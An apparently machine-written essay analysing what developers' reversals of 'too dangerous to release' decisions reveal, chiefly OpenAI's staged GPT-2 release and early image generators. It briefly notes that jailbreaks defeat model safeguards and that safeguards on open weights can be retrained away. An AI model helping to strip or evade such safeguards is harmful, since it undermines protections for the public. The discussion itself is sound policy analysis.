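# What it shows when AI developers release what they once withheld as too dangerous

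## What a reversal can and cannot prove

AI developers sometimes announce that a model, or a finding about models, is too dangerous to release, and later release it. OpenAI withheld its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019 and released it in November. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos in April 2026 and released it with safeguards in June. A hazard claim is a developer's public statement that releasing something would cause or enable serious harm, and a reversal is the later release, in full or in part, of what the developer withheld because of that claim. Anyone who sees a reversal has to decide what to believe about the earlier hazard claim.

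Some observers conclude that the danger was invented. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, noted that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after its warning, and that two months later the model was no longer too dangerous to sell. He traced the pattern, which he called "scare, hype, release", back to GPT-2, whose announcement carried the names of several people who later joined Anthropic. In November 2026, Liu Xiaojie wrote in *模型太强而不敢发布* ("Models too powerful to release") that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly doubted that the public could safely have their unreleased models, and that some members of the public still took such talk for self-flattering marketing. Marcus also points out that the world has not ended. This is weak evidence that the danger was invented, because the public could not use the model during those two months, and a sincere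 developer would have withheld it precisely to prevent harm.

Developers may withhold a model's weights, access to the model, its reasoning traces, or research findings. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and whoever has them can run and alter it without its developer. Customers who have only access send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. Some companies have hidden reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Some have also kept back research findings, from training methods to newly discovered software flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad expert review, sets out a scale of release options for models, from fully closed, through apps and programming interfaces, to weights, data and code that anyone may take. A developer can cut off access at any time, but nobody can recall weights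 once people have downloaded them. So a company that called open weights dangerous and later sells access has reversed only in part, and may not have contradicted itself.

### Three explanations

When a developer releases something it had warned about, the warning may have been sincere and correct at the time, with the danger decreasing later. It may have been sincere but mistaken, because the danger never existed or was much smaller than the developer believed. Or it may have been a pretext for withholding the thing for another reason.

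A developer can easily make a sincere mistake about how dangerous a model is, because harm takes more than a capable model. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), a study of when publication helps attackers more than defenders, points out that attackers must also be able to absorb and apply what they get. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the research but not to have discovered it alone. A developer can judge its model correctly and still misjudge how many people are in that zone. The absence of a disaster does not show that the developer was wrong, since a hazard claim is usually about what could happen, and real risks often come to nothing.

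Safety can be a pretext for withholding a model even when the danger is real. A company might keep its weights secret to protect sales, tell the public that the reason is safety, and happen to be right that the weights would help criminals. Another company might sincerely withhold its weights over a danger that turns out to be imaginary. Proving whether the danger was real therefore doesn't establish whether a company was honest about its motive.

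Releasing a system that was once withheld does not prove that it is safe. The developer may have sincerely and correctly warned of a danger, then released the system under pressure from a rival while the danger was just as large. In that case the warning was right and the release was the mistake. A critic who says the danger was invented cannot also say that the same danger made the release reckless.

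Outsiders rarely have the data to settle what a reversal proves. In September 2026 OpenAI halted the release of a model that had not met its safety threshold. Two researchers quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* supported the decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and added that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford wanted outsiders to have some way to determine how the company had reached its decision.

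### How a hazard fades

A capability becomes less hazardous when people build defences against it. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, call this adaptation: reducing the harm that follows from a given spread of a capability, as opposed to limiting the spread. The policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the time for adaptation is limited, because the cost of matching a given level of performance falls steeply once someone has reached it. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. Withholding a model therefore gives society a limited period, which Toner calls an adaptation buffer, for work such as preparing the operators of critical infrastructure or screening orders of synthetic DNA. A hazard claim of this kind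 holds only for a time, so a developer who makes it sincerely should expect to reverse it.

How long a finding must be withheld for defences to catch up depends on the field. Vendors can often patch a software flaw within weeks and push the fix to every machine automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with HIV, which still had no vaccine when they wrote, and with a weakness in master-key locks, published by a researcher in 2003, that could be fully fixed only by replacing the lock system. If a company withholds a software flaw for two months and then publishes it, new defences are a plausible explanation for the reversal, but they would be a much less plausible one for a finding about pathogens released after the same delay.

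The developer can also add safeguards around the model, such as classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests. The product it then releases is different from the one it held back. But users find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests that its safeguards should block. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the success rate of such attacks has been falling but remains relatively high. And once the weights are public, anyone with the skill can retrain the model to remove the safeguards. Added safeguards are therefore a fair reason for opening access but a much weaker one for publishing weights.

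In a staged release, the developer first releases weaker versions or gives access to limited groups, and watches for misuse before going further. Finding little misuse does not change the hazard, but it lowers the estimate of it, so it can be a sign that the original claim was mistaken. It is poor evidence if the limited group consisted of trusted partners, who were never expected to misuse the model, or if people ran the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor them.

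Withholding something protects nobody if would-be attackers can get the same thing elsewhere. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "counterfactual possession" for cases where the attacker would have acquired the knowledge even without publication. Substitutes can appear quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. But Shevlane and Dafoe reject one popular version of the argument, that another research group will soon publish the same work anyway. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like "rolled out across the whole field", because otherwise each laboratory can justify publishing by pointing to the others, and all of them publish.

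### Marginal risk

Substitutes reduce marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do with available tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines it for models with public weights as the extent to which they raise the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. To estimate it, an analyst identifies the threat and the likely attackers, establishes the existing risk and defences, and looks for evidence that the model adds to that risk. The analyst then assesses how easily defences could adapt and states the assumptions.

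Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier misuse studies against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They also tried the steps themselves on two risks. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, since attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models as well. They judged the marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without consent to be considerable, because open image models let non-experts produce pictures of specific individuals and there was no prospect of a good defence. Such judgments go out of date quickly. By April 2026, most analysts agreed that AI's cyber capabilities had reached a dangerous tipping point, according to Fortune (2026). Kapoor and colleagues also concede that their method does not weigh the benefits of a release and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

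The marginal risk of releasing a model can fall while total risk rises. Suppose a company withholds a model in January because nothing like it is available, and a rival releases an equally capable one in June. Releasing the withheld model would then add almost no risk, since anyone with bad intentions can use the rival's, but the public is in more danger than it was in January. If the first company now releases its model too, the reversal is compatible with its original hazard claim having been right and having since begun to come true.

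The same reasoning, applied release after release, sets no upper limit on risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that, as with the boiling frog, a series of small marginal risks can end in the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that risk could grow exponentially if each new model is compared only with existing models, and recommends that developers not justify publishing weights by comparison with their own previous release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) keeps the baseline comparison and treats the added risk as minimal where a model merely replicates cheap and accessible capabilities. It also notes that a comparison on release day cannot rule out later harm, because people go on modifying the model.

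### Commercial reasons for secrecy

Companies can have reasons to withhold research even when it isn't dangerous, such as keeping the results from rivals. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report that considered withholding some AI research for security reasons, observed that researchers who withheld results at the time usually did so over intellectual property. It also cautioned against using the risk of misuse as an excuse to withhold results. Google DeepMind later imposed a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers so that competitors would not benefit, according to Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times.

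Another reason is fear of copying. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) gives the example of Alpaca, a small model that Stanford researchers built by training Meta's open-weight Llama on ChatGPT's answers, a technique called distillation. Alpaca's output resembled ChatGPT's. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) says that developers may also want to hide which version of a model they are serving, how it spends computing power on an answer, and how its safeguards work. It notes that good safeguards are valuable as trade secrets because they make a model easier to deploy.

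Computing power is scarce, and chips used to serve a model to the public can't be used for research. Interviewers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked researchers whether companies would release models that could speed up AI research. Competitive advantage came up in 12 transcripts as a reason to keep such models internal, and security or the spread of capabilities came up in six. One participant guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1,000,000 in researchers' salaries. These are researchers' expectations, and they do not show what any company has decided.

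Last, a warning can serve as advertising. Some analysts in Fortune's April article dismissed limited releases as a way of creating hype. Unlike the other motives, publicity requires a public warning. A company that only wants to protect a trade secret can stay quiet, as DeepMind could with its embargo, though citing safety may sound better.

Companies sometimes admit that their motives for withholding are mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withholds the model's size, hardware and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives several reasons for hiding a model's reasoning traces, including user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the traces for signs of manipulation. A private email from January 2016, published by the site Internal Tech Emails, is evidence against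 the cynical reading. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Elon Musk that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI, because someone unscrupulous with enough hardware could use shared work to build an unsafe system. He wrote that sharing everything was right for the time being "for recruitment purposes". He thus supported later secrecy on safety grounds while recognising that openness helped the company hire. This is only one email, but it shows that secrecy has commercial disadvantages as well as advantages.

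A company that withholds a technology for both safety and commercial reasons, and says so, is not using safety as a pretext. It is harder to judge a company that has both reasons but mentions only safety. A fair test is whether it would still have withheld the technology without the commercial reason, but outsiders can seldom find this out.

### How far a reversal should move a reader

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) points out that no one can detect intentions. Outsiders have to work from indirect evidence, such as a reversal. The weight of that evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

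In an invented example, a reader thinks a developer's claim of danger is equally likely to be a pretext or sincere, where a sincere claim may be correct or mistaken. The reader assumes that developers reverse 90% of pretexts, since commercial reasons for secrecy tend to lapse, and 60% of sincere claims, since hazards fade and people discover their mistakes. Out of 100 pretexts and 100 sincere claims, developers would then reverse 90 and 60, so 90 of the 150 reversals would be pretexts. Seeing a reversal therefore raises the reader's probability of pretext only from 50% to 60%.

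If nothing bearing on the hazard has changed, a sincere developer has little reason to release. Nobody has built defences or added safeguards, no monitoring has given reassuring results, and no substitute is on the market. The reader therefore puts the probability of release at 0.8 if the claim was a pretext and 0.2 if it was sincere. The ratio is 4, and the chance of pretext rises to 80%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the drop in the probability under sincerity, from 0.6 to 0.2. A reversal alone is weak evidence, and most of the useful evidence is in what happened between the claim and the release.

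The result also depends on the starting estimate. A reader who initially gave pretext a 20% chance would end at about 27% in the first case and 50% in the second.

The first set of figures also implies that continued secrecy is evidence of sincerity. If developers reverse 90 of 100 pretexts and 60 of 100 sincere claims, then 10 pretexts and 40 sincere claims remain unreversed, and the chance of pretext among these is 20%. Continued secrecy would then be stronger evidence of sincerity than a reversal is of pretext. This assumes that commercial reasons for secrecy lapse. If a trade secret keeps its value, a developer can withhold it for decades whether the claim of danger was sincere or a pretext.

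## GPT-2: withheld in February 2019, released in November

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that continues whatever text its user supplies. OpenAI, then a small research laboratory, trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI published a paper about GPT-2, samples of its writing and a small version of the model, but withheld the full version. It released two intermediate versions before releasing the full one on 5 November. OpenAI published its reasons and some of its evidence at each step, so outsiders can compare the original warning with what followed.

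### The February announcement

The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and could often stay on a subject for a page or more. On familiar subjects such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, about half of its attempts were reasonable. It also repeated itself, changed subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI reported all of this in its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), where it also explained that it was withholding the model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology".

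OpenAI could imagine people using such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing, and abusive or faked social media posts. It offered little evidence for any of these uses. The closest it came to an experiment was training a version further on Amazon reviews, which could then write a review for a given star rating. OpenAI withheld the full model's weights, the training data, and the training code.

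OpenAI called withholding GPT-2 an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model and publish it themselves, but argued that withholding it would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the consequences. The company was claiming only to gain time, as with the adaptation buffer that Toner later described.

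OpenAI was less clear about what it would do when the time ran out. It promised to discuss its strategy publicly again in six months, but it didn't commit to a release or say what would have to change before it released the model. Without such a condition, nobody outside the company could later check whether the November release followed from the reasons it gave in February.

The phrase "too dangerous to release", by which many people remember the episode, came from headline writers and does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. The Independent ran an article by Cockburn (2019) the next day under the headline *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, and Wired used a similar headline. Seven years later, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* still put the phrase in quotation marks and attributed it to OpenAI. A company that is unsure and wants six months of discussion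 has less to take back when it later releases a program than one that has declared it too dangerous for the public. But OpenAI had made such headlines likely by letting a few journalists try the full model before it published the research.

### Objections in 2019

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model but criticised how it did so. Journalists had used the full model but academics had not, which made it hard to judge how advanced or frightening it was. OpenAI had given a bulleted list of risks, but EFF wanted a rigorous assessment and pointed out that powerful actors could recreate everything on the list. EFF also worried that private laboratories, which already had reasons to keep their data and code secret, might take OpenAI's decision as permission to do so. It asked OpenAI to give academic researchers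 the full model.

EFF's sharpest criticism concerned the term "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security. A security researcher who finds a flaw waits to publish it until someone has patched it. No vendor can patch believable fake text. Society has to adapt to it, and people can't adapt to something they aren't allowed to examine. EFF concluded that no period of secrecy would reduce the risk, which would only grow as powerful institutions reproduced the work. EFF was right that no patch would ever mark the end of the waiting period. But its conclusion goes a little too far, since researchers can work on detecting machine-written text while the best generators are still scarce, as several groups did in the following months.

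The machine learning researcher Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait, according to an essay from that week linked by Zeus News. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* reproduced a news story GPT-2 wrote about a nuclear security investigation that never happened, and called it impressive but not terrifying, because anyone could easily check that it was false.

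OpenAI had defenders too. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* conceded that Photoshop had long made fake media possible, but argued that faking had never been so easy and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), an essay on the site of the research and teaching group fast.ai, set out the case for release because its author thought nobody had yet given it much thought, but didn't claim to know the right answer.

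Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, answered the critics in an interview for MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Clark argued that if researchers ever build artificial general intelligence (AGI), they will need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that someone has to create those examples if none exist. His argument doesn't show that GPT-2 was dangerous, because practice can be useful even with a harmless model. Nor was practice a hidden motive, since OpenAI had said in February that it hoped the decision would serve as a case study.

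### Staged release as a method

In May OpenAI switched to staged release. In November it described staged release as its "original" plan, but the February announcement contains no such plan, and MIT Technology Review called the May policy a revision.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Main grounds OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | Researchers could experiment with a much weaker model |
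| May | 355 million | 23% | Many others could already train a model this capable |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% | Monitoring had found no malicious use, and useful applications had appeared |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | People found its text only slightly more credible than the August model's, and there was no strong evidence of misuse |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

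In May OpenAI listed factors it had weighed in deciding to publish the second model, including how easily various users could get coherent text from each size, how much a human had to help, when others were likely to publish something similar, and whether anyone had misused the versions already available. It set no thresholds for these. In August it added that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, or a finding by a partner, could still change its plan to release the full model.

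The method depends on an unreliable inference from small models to larger ones. Spammers will ignore a model they find too incoherent but may take up one twice the size. OpenAI knew this, and wrote in November that misuse would become more likely as text generators became more reliable and coherent. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says gradual deployment works best when releases are frequent and differ only slightly. Each GPT-2 release was at least twice as large as the one before. A bad result could also have stopped the next release but not undone the last one.

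While releasing GPT-2 in stages, OpenAI gave selected partners early access to the larger models, and by August four research organisations were studying the full version. It also published about 250,000 samples from each model so that others could work on detection. These steps partly met EFF's request, though four selected partners are a small part of the academic world.

For a while other organisations followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, withheld a large version of its GPT-2-based conversation program. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington at first withheld the larger versions of GROVER, a model that writes fake news and helps detect it. The startup AI21 Labs released only a small version of its text generator.

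### What the studies found

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University tested whether people believed GPT-2's news stories. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had chosen some of the samples to imitate a disinformation operation. The result is therefore better evidence of what a propagandist could do with GPT-2 than of what GPT-2 could do unattended, and OpenAI's February warning had been about deception at scale. The study also measured belief in single articles, not whether reading them changed anyone's opinion or vote.

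OpenAI wrote that it had become "generally more cautious about releasing language models" because of the Cornell result and a finding that GROVER's articles could be more plausible than propaganda written by people. It released the 774-million-parameter model in the same post.

Cornell then surveyed people on the credibility of text from three sizes of GPT-2. On a ten-point scale, the 355-million model scored 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. In November, OpenAI gave the small difference between the last two as a reason for releasing the full model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* later advised developers not to rely on comparisons with their own previous releases, and this case illustrates why. The score rose by 0.84 points between the 355-million model and the full one, but OpenAI's comparison left out 0.65 of those points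 because it had already released the 774-million model in August.

A second partner, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism, studied what extremists could do with GPT-2. Its researchers fine-tuned the model, training it further on a smaller body of text, for four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could write propaganda for each. This showed that such misuse was possible, but not that any extremist group wanted to do it or that the output would have persuaded more people than what such groups already wrote themselves.

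Detection was the most obvious defence, but it was not ready. OpenAI trained a classifier that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, and judged this too inaccurate to use without other evidence. In August it had estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. To see why the difference matters, suppose that a website checks a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written, with a detector that is 95% accurate on both machine and human posts. It catches 9,500 machine posts but wrongly flags 49,500 human ones, so about five out of six flagged posts were written by humans. At 99.9% accuracy it would wrongly flag only 990 human posts, about one in eleven of those flagged. OpenAI also found that text from larger or fine-tuned models was harder to detect. It published its detector, although this helped adversaries learn to evade it.

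Finally, OpenAI watched for misuse. In November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but had found no code or documentation for either and no instances. According to its technical report on the releases, OpenAI monitored public forums, including ones with a history of spreading disinformation. The people there who talked about misusing GPT-2 seemed to understand little about machine learning, and OpenAI thought that press coverage of the February announcement had prompted much of the talk. OpenAI acknowledged that states and similarly well-equipped actors are harder to monitor. A government propaganda office is unlikely to plan its work on a public forum, so the monitoring was reasonable evidence about amateurs but very little evidence about professionals.

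OpenAI released GPT-2 even though its partners had shown that people believed the model's text and that extremists could adapt the model, and the main technical defence fell short of the company's own standard. These facts don't make the release wrong, since other developers' models had changed the situation. But better defences had not reduced the hazard, and OpenAI had set no thresholds, so readers cannot tell what finding would have stopped the release.

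### Replications

By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. NVIDIA had trained a model of the same design with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the version OpenAI was withholding. As far as OpenAI knew, nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. Someone soon did, and by November others had published larger language models.

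In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had built his own version of the full model and would publish it. He decided not to after talking with people at OpenAI and elsewhere. He had come to think that GPT-2 itself mattered less than the need for researchers to establish habits of caution before somebody built something truly dangerous.

Two master's students at Brown University trained a model the size of the full GPT-2 and published its weights. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported that the students had no earlier experience in language modelling and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google supplied. The model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the tests they ran. They argued that OpenAI's strategy worked only if GPT-2 was hard to reproduce, and that it was not. They also argued that withholding large language models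 held back defences against machine-written text, because these models were the best tools for recognising it. Cohen also told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI's policy slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

The students adapted the code of GROVER, used a text encoder that OpenAI had released with its small models, and followed OpenAI's published description of how it had collected its training data. OpenAI had withheld the finished model but released much of what a competent person needed to rebuild it. Needing $50,000 (or a gift of computing from Google) and some months of skilled work would still have put off an ordinary spammer, but that barrier disappeared once the students published their weights.

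Their work also supports the claim about defence. To train their model they built OpenWebText, an imitation of OpenAI's secret training data. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students*, the dataset helped develop RoBERTa, a Facebook language model, and in early 2023 people were downloading it up to 1.2 million times a month. OpenAI built its November detector on RoBERTa, so the company's own defensive tool owed something to the students' work.

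Gokaslan told the university that OpenAI never released GPT-2's training data or training code. If so, OpenAI only partly reversed its decision, releasing the weights, which it had presented as the danger, but withholding materials that would mostly have helped other researchers.

### What OpenAI stood to gain

OpenAI had no text-generating product to protect in 2019. It began giving outside developers access to its models in June 2020, seven months after releasing GPT-2, according to its *Language model safety and misuse*. It was also under no pressure to match a rival's secrecy, since Google had published its language model BERT in full less than six months before the February announcement. If OpenAI had cited safety to protect a trade secret, it would have had more reason to keep the secret in November, when it was closer to having a commercial business, than in February.

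Funding is harder to rule out as a motive. In March 2019, less than a month after the announcement, OpenAI set up a company in which investors could earn a capped return, and in July Microsoft said it would invest $1 billion. A laboratory that needs investors benefits from headlines about the power of its work. The announcement also ended with an invitation to apply for jobs. The timing fits a publicity stunt, but it fits a sincere warning nearly as well, since OpenAI would have been looking for money in either case.

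Two earlier documents make it less likely that the announcement was purely a publicity stunt. In its charter, published nearly a year before, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. Sutskever had said something similar in a private email to Musk in 2016. The content of the announcement also makes a stunt less likely, because a publicist would probably have left out the underwater fires and the admission that others could build the same thing. OpenAI's staff may have believed the warning and also enjoyed the attention.

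The release adds little evidence that OpenAI's safety concerns were a pretext. Between February and November, other groups published comparable and larger models, and OpenAI looked for misuse and found hardly any. A company with sincere concerns might well have released the model under those conditions.

### Clark's retrospective and later misuse

Clark, who had by then left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic, looked back on the decision in issue 375 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2024). He concluded that OpenAI had named the right misuses but expected them too soon, and that as of 2024 they mattered less than it had thought. Everything on the February list did happen, he wrote, but mostly with much better systems that appeared far later.

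Clark gives several reasons for the error. OpenAI had asked what an evil version of itself would do with GPT-2, but few organisations have comparable skill and money. Most people who misuse such technology want it to be easy to use, and misuse grew once products such as ChatGPT let anyone use a language model by typing into a box. OpenAI had also run too few experiments. It had compared synthetic news with real news, which he thinks was helpful, but had nothing to support the claim that people would use GPT-2 to impersonate others.

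Clark also suspects that the caution backfired, because other researchers resented the break with the norm of openness and built their own models to prove OpenAI wrong. Simply releasing GPT-2 might have led to fewer replications. The Brown students are partial evidence for this, since they wrote that they wanted to show how easy replication was. GROVER, which Clark also lists, is weaker evidence because its makers withheld the large versions at first and had their own interest in detecting fake news.

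Nobody could have restricted models of this kind for long, because the cost of training them fell sharply. Clark estimated that GPT-2 originally cost $100,000 to train, double a public estimate, and would cost $250 to train in 2024, or $500 if that figure is also doubled. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) put the cost of training a comparable model at about $20.

Clark was also making a political argument, using the episode to explain why he had become sceptical of proposals such as licences for AI developers. A story about overconfident forecasters suits that purpose. Still, his admission of error carries some weight because he had helped to make the decision and publicly defended it. The admission is what one would expect from someone who had been sincere and mistaken, though someone who had joined in a stunt would have little reason to confess to it five years later.

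Other evidence from the period mostly supports his view. After two years of offering access to its models, OpenAI wrote that misuse often took "different forms than we feared most". In May 2024 it announced that it had shut down five covert influence campaigns, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, which had used its models to write posts and articles. It judged that the models had not meaningfully enlarged the campaigns' audiences. Some were run by the kind of operator that the forum monitoring of 2019 could not have detected. OpenAI caught them because they were using its own service, and it would have been much less likely to notice a campaign that ran a downloaded model.

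In Clark's opinion, the most disruptive use so far was mass-producing low-grade content for money, which OpenAI had not listed. Maintainers of open-source software encountered a version of this. The Decoder reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux kernel, described receiving "AI slop", security reports written by AI that were obviously wrong. By 2026 the reports had become good, and people worried instead about models that could find and exploit real flaws. OpenAI's February list didn't include that use either, although OpenAI had said there would be applications it couldn't anticipate.

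The February warning was about large language models in general, and as a forecast it was roughly right about the kinds of misuse but too early. It was a much weaker reason for withholding GPT-2 in particular, because the people who later used language models for deception used better ones. Keeping GPT-2 secret permanently would have prevented very little of that deception.

### How people have used the episode since

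In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, the only way to prepare was to practise by treating existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as it had with GPT-2. Nolan reports that Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release and later led policy research at OpenAI, publicly denied that the decision about GPT-2 had anything to do with expecting a sudden leap. He said that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, and that many security experts had thanked it for its caution. He feared that the new account would put the burden of proof on anyone who raised a concern, so that the company would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

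The documents from 2019 partly support each side. Clark said at the time that OpenAI wanted practice for the day when someone builds AGI, which fits the company's later account. But he did not say that AGI would come suddenly, and neither did OpenAI in its February announcement, which gave specific misuses as the reason for caution. Brundage's description fits the period from May onwards better than it fits February, when OpenAI had not yet said it would release a larger version.

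The disagreement matters for judging the first hazard claim. If OpenAI deliberately treated GPT-2 more cautiously than its power justified, then it knew in 2019 that the model itself was not very dangerous. Its warning would have overstated the risk as the company saw it, but would not have been a full pretext, since OpenAI openly called the decision an experiment. If Brundage is right, the caution was proportionate to what the company knew. Clark's retrospective is closer to Brundage's view. He recalls people who were obsessed with a strange new technology and thought its misuse was near.

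Other critics besides Marcus returned to GPT-2 in 2026. AInauten's *Be skeptical of OpenAI's rogue hacker agent story* summarises an essay in which John Thickstun starts from GPT-2 and argues that when OpenAI proclaims its AI dangerous, investors hear that it is powerful. The Decoder contrasted GPT-2 with Claude Mythos, saying that OpenAI had offered worries about text that was passable at best, whereas Anthropic could point to thousands of real software flaws that its model had found.

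The Decoder also observed that staged release had not caught on. After 2019 most companies chose to test their models, add safeguards and then release them. In August 2019 Chip Huyen, then an engineer at NVIDIA, thought staged release had achieved little for GPT-2 because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent for later projects.

Simon Willison, a software developer quoted by The Decoder, understood why people are still suspicious when developers withhold a model. He wrote of Mythos that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but he expected that the caution was warranted in this case.

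## Image generators that were opened and voice cloning that was held back

Between 2022 and 2024, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft withheld programs that make realistic pictures or copy people's voices. They feared the programs would be used for deception and impersonation, as OpenAI had feared with GPT-2, and that image generators would also be used to make pornography. OpenAI opened its image generator to everyone within six months. The companies withholding voice cloning were much slower to open it, although other firms were already selling it.

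### DALL-E 2 and Imagen in the spring of 2022

DALL-E 2 makes pictures from written descriptions and can edit parts of existing pictures. When OpenAI announced it on 6 April 2022, the company called it a research project, not a commercial product, according to *Move over, Photoshop* (Kahn, 2022). OpenAI gave access only to screened testers, because people could use the program to make racist memes, propaganda or pornography. The company had tried to remove such images from the training data, and it used filters and human reviewers to check the program's output.

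OpenAI's warning was conditional from the start. In a passage quoted by the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, OpenAI said that "without sufficient guardrails" such models could produce "a wide range of deceptive and otherwise harmful content". Later releasing the model with guardrails would not contradict that warning, provided that the guardrails work.

The strictest limits were on faces. OpenAI asked its testers not to share realistic pictures that included them. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) attributed this to biases the model had learned in training, while The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* attributed the company's caution to fear that fake pictures of celebrities and politicians would be used for fraud.

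Google announced a rival model, Imagen, in May and another, Parti, soon afterwards, but released neither. On its Imagen page, Google mentioned misuse but wrote more about bias. It had trained Imagen partly on LAION-400M, a collection of images from the web known to contain pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. In Google's own small tests, Imagen tended to give people lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. For Parti, Google also raised concerns about deepfakes, which are convincing fake images or recordings of real people, and the misinformation they could spread.

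Google said it would not release either model for public use "without further safeguards in place". This is a release condition, a statement made when a model is withheld of what must change before it is released. OpenAI had given no such condition for GPT-2. For Parti, Google said it planned to work on filtering prompts and outputs, recalibrating the model and measuring its bias. But it did not say how well any of these safeguards had to work, so almost any filter could have satisfied the condition.

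### Before and after Stable Diffusion

The startup Stability AI gave its image generator, Stable Diffusion, to just over a thousand researchers in August 2022. The model lacked the filters that stopped DALL-E 2 from depicting public figures (ETCentric, *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator*, 2022). Someone leaked the weights within days, and Stability AI published them on 22 August (Willison, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, 2022). The model needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a good home computer had. The company's announcement, also titled *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, asked people to use the model ethically and said they could "readily" adjust the settings of the included safety classifier.

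OpenAI loosened its rules on DALL-E 2 three times before that date and twice in the six weeks after it.

| Date in 2022 | What OpenAI newly allowed | Distance from Stable Diffusion's release | New safeguards it named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 May | Up to 1,000 new users a week | 96 days before | Better text filters and tuned detection of violations |
| 21 June | Sharing realistic faces of people who do not exist | 62 days before | Blocks on likenesses of any public figure and on uploaded faces |
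| 20 July | Invitations to 1 million people, and paid use | 33 days before | More accurate filters and techniques against realistic images of real people's faces |
| 20 September | Uploading and editing real people's faces | 29 days after | Stronger filters and new ways to detect and respond to misuse |
| 28 September | Signing up without a waitlist | 37 days after | None beyond those of 20 September |

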